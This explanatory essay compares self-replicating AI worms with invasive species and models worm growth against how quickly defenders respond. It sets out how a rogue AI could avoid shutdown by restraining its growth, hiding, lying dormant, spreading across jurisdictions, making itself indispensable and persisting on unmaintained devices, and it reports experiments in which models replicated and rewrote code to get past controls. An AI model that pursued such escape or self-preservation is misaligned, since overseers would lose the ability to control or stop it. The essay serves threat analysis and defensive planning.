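WannaCry spread so fast because it used what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which takes over widely used software without the user doing anything. They think the need for such an exploit is the main obstacle to a repeat. The AI worms in the 2026 experiments mostly relied on more ordinary weaknesses and had to work through them machine by machine.

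### The lag measured in doublings

Before defenders act, a worm multiplies by 2^(L/T), where L is the response lag and T is the doubling time. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double in days, so one column assumes three days. The other uses the 50 minutes that a model needed for each hop in Palisade's demonstration, and assumes every copy keeps up that pace.

| Response lag | Doubles every 3 days | Doubles every 50 minutes |
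|---|---|---|
| 7 hours (WannaCry's off switch) | 1.07-fold | 340-fold |
| 1 day | 1.3-fold | 470 million-fold |
| 14 days (median dwell time) | 25-fold | More than any supply of machines |
| 30 days | 1,024-fold | More than any supply of machines |
| 43 days (median time to a full fix) | 21,000-fold | More than any supply of machines |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Adding the medians for the separate stages would not give the lag, because they come from different attacks and the stages overlap. Defenders can disconnect infected machines before anyone has written a patch, and for a known flaw the patch may exist before the worm does.

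The most important assumption is that the doubling time stays constant. Each new copy would have to find a new victim as quickly as the first one did, which becomes harder as the worm uses up the easy targets. In Guan and colleagues' small test network, the number of copies grew roughly in a straight line. At its average rate there, the worm would have had about 84 copies after 30 days instead of 1,000. Growth on the open internet could stay exponential for longer, though. In the 50-minute column, only the number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach limits the total.

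Suppose that owners have patched 65 per cent of the machines, as in Abbasi's data after four weeks, and that the worm tries machines at random. Before any removals, it would then grow at 35 per cent of the rate it would have with no machines patched. To make the three-day worm decline, defenders who start removing copies at that point would have to find and remove the average copy within about 12 days. That is slightly faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days, so it seems achievable. For the 50-minute worm, they would have only 3.4 hours. People who investigate each case by hand can't work that fast, so defenders would need automatic removal, which the NCSC doesn't yet trust.

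### Compared with the enemies of plants and animals

Human defenders respond far faster than natural enemies in calendar time. Local enemies seem to need at least 50 years to build up against an introduced plant, about 600 times as long as a 30-day human response. But this advantage can disappear when response time is measured by how many times the invader doubles.

| | Doubling time | Response lag | Doublings before response |
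|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced plant (illustration) | 5 years | 50 years | 10 |
| Covid-19 in Europe, early 2020 | 3 days | 9 days | 3 |
| WannaCry | 1.2 hours | 7 hours | 6 |
| AI worm on household devices (illustration) | 3 days | 30 days | 10 |
| AI worm at laboratory speed (illustration) | 50 minutes | 1 day | 29 |

On these figures, defenders who take a month to stop the slower AI worm do no better than the plant's enemies do in 50 years. To do as well against the faster worm, they would have to act within about eight hours. The plant is only one example, and a tree that doubles every 20 years would double fewer than three times in those 50 years.

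Defenders have one advantage that the table leaves out. People can patch machines before a worm exists, whereas parasites can't build up on an invader before it arrives. Every machine that had Microsoft's patch before WannaCry was closed to that route from the start. The machines still open when a worm appears are therefore largely those in the long tail, whose owners are least likely to respond quickly.

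## Could an invader that plans ahead avoid the bust?

The comparison between defenders and natural enemies rests on the assumption that a worm spreads as fast as it can. Plants, animals and microbes generally do, because they can't foresee that enemies will build up against them. A capable AI could foresee this, because language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including accounts of how security teams find and remove worms. An AI that used this knowledge might avoid the boom that provokes defenders to respond.

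An invader that plans ahead could lengthen the response lag by restraining its growth so that nobody has a reason to look for it, or by staying hidden while it spreads. It could spread its dependencies across companies and countries so that no single one could cut off most of its copies. It could also make itself useful to the people who might remove it, which would keep the death rate, h, low even after they knew it was there.

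Planning ahead could help an invader avoid the bust only if it provides something that evolution doesn't already, and if the benefit is greater than what the invader loses by being careful. Defenders can also plan, which might cancel the advantage.

### What invaders achieve without foresight

In September 2009, students on a field trip pulled a net through Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and found it full of spiny water fleas, a tiny non-native crustacean that nobody had recorded there before. The lake contained billions of them. *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that mud from the lake bed held the animals' spines from at least ten years earlier, so the population had escaped as many as 200 rounds of sampling. Warm summers had kept the population small. The summer of 2009 was unusually cold, and the water fleas multiplied and laid so many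 eggs that they stayed abundant when warm summers returned.

Spear and colleagues define a sleeper population as an established non-native population that stays scarce and does no noticeable harm, but can become invasive when its environment changes. A population in early exponential growth also looks rare, but it will become common without any outside change, whereas a sleeper population may stay scarce indefinitely. Fig trees in Florida did not spread for decades, until the wasps that pollinate them arrived. On Santa Cruz Island in California, fennel stayed scarce for more than a century until people removed the livestock that grazed there.

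Sleepers get much of the benefit that an invader might gain by planning ahead. People don't notice them, and enemies that need an abundant host can't multiply on them. But sleepers don't choose when to erupt, and many may never do so.

Evolution also helps populations survive countermeasures, as when pests become resistant to pesticides. The Quillette essay on feral AI points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. But evolution responds only after losses. Myxoma virus killed nearly all the rabbits in some parts of Australia before resistance could spread. An AI that anticipated a countermeasure could change before it lost any copies.

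A species that stays rare also evolves slowly. Hawks, in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, summarises work by the biologists Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé, who concluded that populations of fewer than about 50 are unlikely to evolve improvements. They also concluded that natural selection is weak until there are about 1,000 individuals, because chance largely determines which variants survive in smaller populations. An AI could avoid this limit, since a single copy could rewrite its own software. The ability to improve while rare may be the biggest advantage of planning ahead.

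### People as a test case

People are the only invader whose planning we can examine over thousands of years. In *Post-invasion demography of prehistoric humans in South America*, Goldberg, Mychajliw and Hadly (2016) treated the settlement of that continent as an invasion. They collected 5,464 radiocarbon dates from 1,147 archaeological sites. Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of once-living material such as charcoal and bone. Larger populations leave more remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough guide to how many people were alive then.

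In Goldberg and colleagues' reconstruction, people spread across South America quickly, and the population doubled about every 530 years. Growth slowed as the population became denser, as it does in many invasive species. The population levelled off by about 9,000 years ago, then rose and fell around a constant average for roughly 4,000 years. It had also peaked early, about 11,000 years ago, and then dropped abruptly. The researchers were tempted to read this as an overshoot, perhaps linked to the extinction of the large mammals that people hunted.

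These people could plan, and some grew squash, peppers and maize. But for thousands of years their crops only supplemented hunting and barely raised the number of people the land could support. Sustained growth began about 5,500 years ago, when many communities settled down and came to depend on farming, and the population roughly tripled by 2,000 years ago. Planning seems to have mattered only once people could use it to raise their carrying capacity.

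Farming didn't prevent population busts. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes a 2013 study led by Stephen Shennan, which challenged the assumption that technology protects human populations from large swings. Radiocarbon dates from 12 regions of western Europe showed that in ten of them the population rose significantly when farming arrived and then fell. Some declines may have been as large as 30 to 60 per cent, the range historians give for the Black Death. According to Complexity Science Hub's *POPULATION HAS NOT ONLY GROWN*, the decline in central Europe came 300 to 500 years after farmers first settled, and some regions emptied almost completely.

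Shennan's team found no link with climate and could only speculate about the cause. Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, tested two explanations by simulating farming villages across the continent. When only the climate varied, the simulated populations fluctuated too little and too fast to match the archaeological data. When crowded villages also fought each other, the booms and busts resembled those in the data. Conflict could therefore have caused the pattern, but the simulations don't prove that it did. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* supports the view that climate was involved. If Kondor and colleagues are right, the enemies that ended these booms were other people, who could also plan ahead.

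Disease is another possible cause. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, analysed DNA from 132 people buried in a tomb at Bury, north of Paris. Burials stopped around 3000 BC. When they resumed, most of the dead came from a different population with roots further south, and pollen shows that forest had grown back in the region in the meantime. The team found plague bacteria in three of 74 people from the earlier burials and one of 51 from the later ones. That is too few to show that plague caused the decline, although an epidemic's victims may have been buried elsewhere or not at all.

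### How reliable are these reconstructions?

Riris and Arroyo-Kalin (2019), in *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change*, found three periods of population decline between about 8,600 and 6,000 years ago, beginning when rainfall became unusually erratic. They dispute the idea that the population was fluctuating around a ceiling. On their account, climate caused the busts and the population's own growth mattered less. The far south, where rainfall was steadier, declined less.

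Both South American studies, like Shennan's, add up the probable ages of many samples and treat the total as a measure of population. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, argue that this method is statistically invalid and that archaeologists should stop using it. Scientists use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates, and irregularities in the curve can produce peaks and troughs unrelated to population. Archaeologists also often choose to date the oldest or youngest sample at a site, which makes the beginning and end of a culture look more populous than they were. Heaton and colleagues also reject the kind of significance test that Shennan's team used.

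Other evidence is mixed. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports the method by showing that its results correlate with the share of young people in cemeteries, which rises when birth rates rise. But the dip in the cemetery data alone isn't statistically significant. *Tracing long-term demographic changes*, which estimates population from settlements, found no steep fall after the early growth in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. The growth that followed farming is therefore better established than any particular bust. The decline near Paris is one of the stronger cases, because DNA, pollen and burial records all point to it.

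### What foresight changed later

Human foresight became much more effective in the last few centuries, when people learned enough to act before an enemy did. Vaccination, which Edward Jenner tested against smallpox in 1796, protects people from a disease they haven't caught. London began building its main sewers in 1859, mostly to get rid of the smell, and had no major cholera epidemic after 1866. In the twentieth century, factories began to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Vaccines and sewers lowered the death rate, and fertiliser raised the carrying capacity. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion.

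It is too early to say whether people have avoided a bust or only postponed one. Elizabeth Hadly says in Stanford News' *Populations of early human settlers grew like an 'invasive species'* that humans respond like any other invasive species, which implies a crash before the population stabilises. Her co-author Alexis Mychajliw says in Popular Science's *Humans Spread Over South America Like An Invasive Species* that it is unclear whether people can invent a way out of the planet's limits.

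The human case suggests that, to avoid a bust, an intelligent invader also needs knowledge of its enemies and the means to act on it, which people took thousands of years to acquire. An AI would start with much of that knowledge. But it would face security teams, who can anticipate its actions in a way that smallpox couldn't anticipate a vaccine.

### What caution costs

Slow growth makes a worm less conspicuous on any given day, but it also gives people more days in which to notice it. If each copy has the same daily chance, d, of being noticed, we can estimate how many discoveries people will make before the worm reaches N copies:

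expected discoveries ≈ d × N × T / 0.69

Here T is the doubling time in days. For example, a worm might need 10,000 copies to do serious damage, and each copy might have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of being noticed.

| Doubling time | Daily chance of noticing a copy | Time to reach 10,000 copies | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 in 10,000 | 40 days | 4.3 |
| 30 days | 1 in 10,000 | 400 days | 43 |
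| 30 days | 1 in 100,000 | 400 days | 4.3 |
| 30 days | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 days | 0.43 |

Growing ten times more slowly helps only if it also makes each copy more than ten times harder to notice. If it makes each copy 100 times harder to notice, the chance that nobody finds any of them rises from about 1 per cent to 65 per cent. But better detection can suddenly remove that advantage. Spear and colleagues report that surveys for DNA in the water of a Chicago waterway found Asian carp with less than one person-day of work, while traditional electrofishing had needed 93 person-days.

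During the extra year, owners would also fix many of the flaws the worm relies on, and its model would fall further behind the models available to defenders.

Restraint is also hard to maintain if copies can change. If one copy in 10,000 lost its restraint and doubled every three days while the others doubled every 30, its descendants would outnumber all the others by about 26 to one after 60 days. Their rapid growth could expose the whole population. Copies may avoid this problem by staying identical, but then they can't rewrite themselves to adapt.

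The other strategies also have drawbacks. Spreading across more networks exposes the AI to more security teams. Making itself useful can work well, but it usually makes the AI visible. The Nile perch became valuable without any planning, and many people around Lake Victoria now want to keep it. An AI that people find useful and can still switch off is an ordinary product. It becomes dangerous if people depend on it so much that they won't switch it off.

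### METR's rogue replication analysis

In rogue replication, AI agents copy themselves and keep running without anyone's permission. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an early analysis of this threat in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* cites METR and divides the ability to replicate this way into four parts: earning money, obtaining computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles such as new security measures.

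The idea of autonomous AI replication was influential. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention (2025)* groups METR's model of autonomous replication with similar models from OpenAI and DeepMind, all of which count self-replication as a core capability. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also tracked self-replication. They add that a rogue agent faces more barriers than a worm that people launch.

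Experiments since 2024 support some parts of the threat model much better than others.

| Part of the threat model | Evidence since 2024 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Installing copies | One model copied itself through a chain of servers in four countries | Success against active defenders |
| Obtaining computing power | Two models took over AISI's hardest test network in every completed run | Success against active defenders |
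| Adapting to obstacles | A worm sometimes rewrote its code to get past security controls | Survival of a long effort to remove it |
| Earning money | Not tested in the three worm experiments | A population that pays its own costs |

The strategies in the foresight argument depend most on abilities that these experiments didn't test. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AISI's December results suggest that models have since improved at gaining access, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could hide for months.

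However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception and taking resources without permission, and reports that all seven have appeared in experiments or in systems already in use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places recent incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. These incidents show that models sometimes behave in worrying ways, but a model carrying out a long plan would be stronger evidence.

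*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and argues that shutting down servers would no longer work once AI could replicate reliably. This claim seems too strong, because hosting companies could still disconnect many copies, and an AI that buys computing power depends on sellers who can refuse it.

### Defenders can plan before anything is released

Besides patching machines in advance, defenders can plan how to detect an AI that is trying to hide. *Signals in the Noise (2026)* describes a hypothetical agent that runs inside an AI laboratory and expects to be modified or shut down. Over several weeks, it quietly obtains more computing power and slowly copies itself elsewhere. The scenario is meant to help people design ways of detecting such an agent from public information before they need them.

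*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* recommends that organisations limit how many copies an agent can make, what resources it can use and how much it can spend in total. Organisations can also avoid using models capable enough to replicate. These limits work only on agents the organisation still controls. Once a population has escaped, nobody has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere.

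Defenders who have the same model as the invader can also run it thousands of times on test networks, see which strategies it chooses, and prepare for them. This works less well if the model can tell it is being tested.

Planning can also go wrong when people misunderstand the threat. California officials assumed that each outbreak of non-native fruit flies came from a new arrival, so they restricted shipping to keep the flies out. Spear and colleagues describe later evidence that a small population had persisted in the state all along, so these restrictions couldn't stop the outbreaks. Security teams could make the same mistake if they treated each new infection as a separate break-in while copies of the AI remained hidden on a neglected device.

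### Who gains more from foresight?

Before an AI starts to spread, foresight mostly helps defenders, because they control the machines and can fix weaknesses the AI would need. Defenders also have the advantage if the AI must grow large to achieve its aims, since each extra copy and day gives them another chance to notice it.

The advantage shifts to the invader if it can wait. If an AI had 100 copies, each with a one in a million chance of being noticed per day, the first discovery would take about 27 years on average. The AI might do little harm in that time, but a newly discovered software flaw could trigger an outbreak, as the cold summer did in Lake Mendota. With 100 copies already in place and a three-day doubling time, the AI would be about 20 days ahead of a worm that starts with one copy.

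Defenders can act against a hidden population without finding it. If owners wipe and rebuild every machine about once every 60 days, and this removes any copy on it, they add a death rate of about 0.017 per day. A population that doubles more slowly than about every 42 days would then shrink. To survive, the AI would have to spread faster and accept a greater risk of discovery. Routine rebuilding gives no protection on routers and TV boxes that nobody maintains, so an invader that spreads slowly to stay hidden would have its best chance there.
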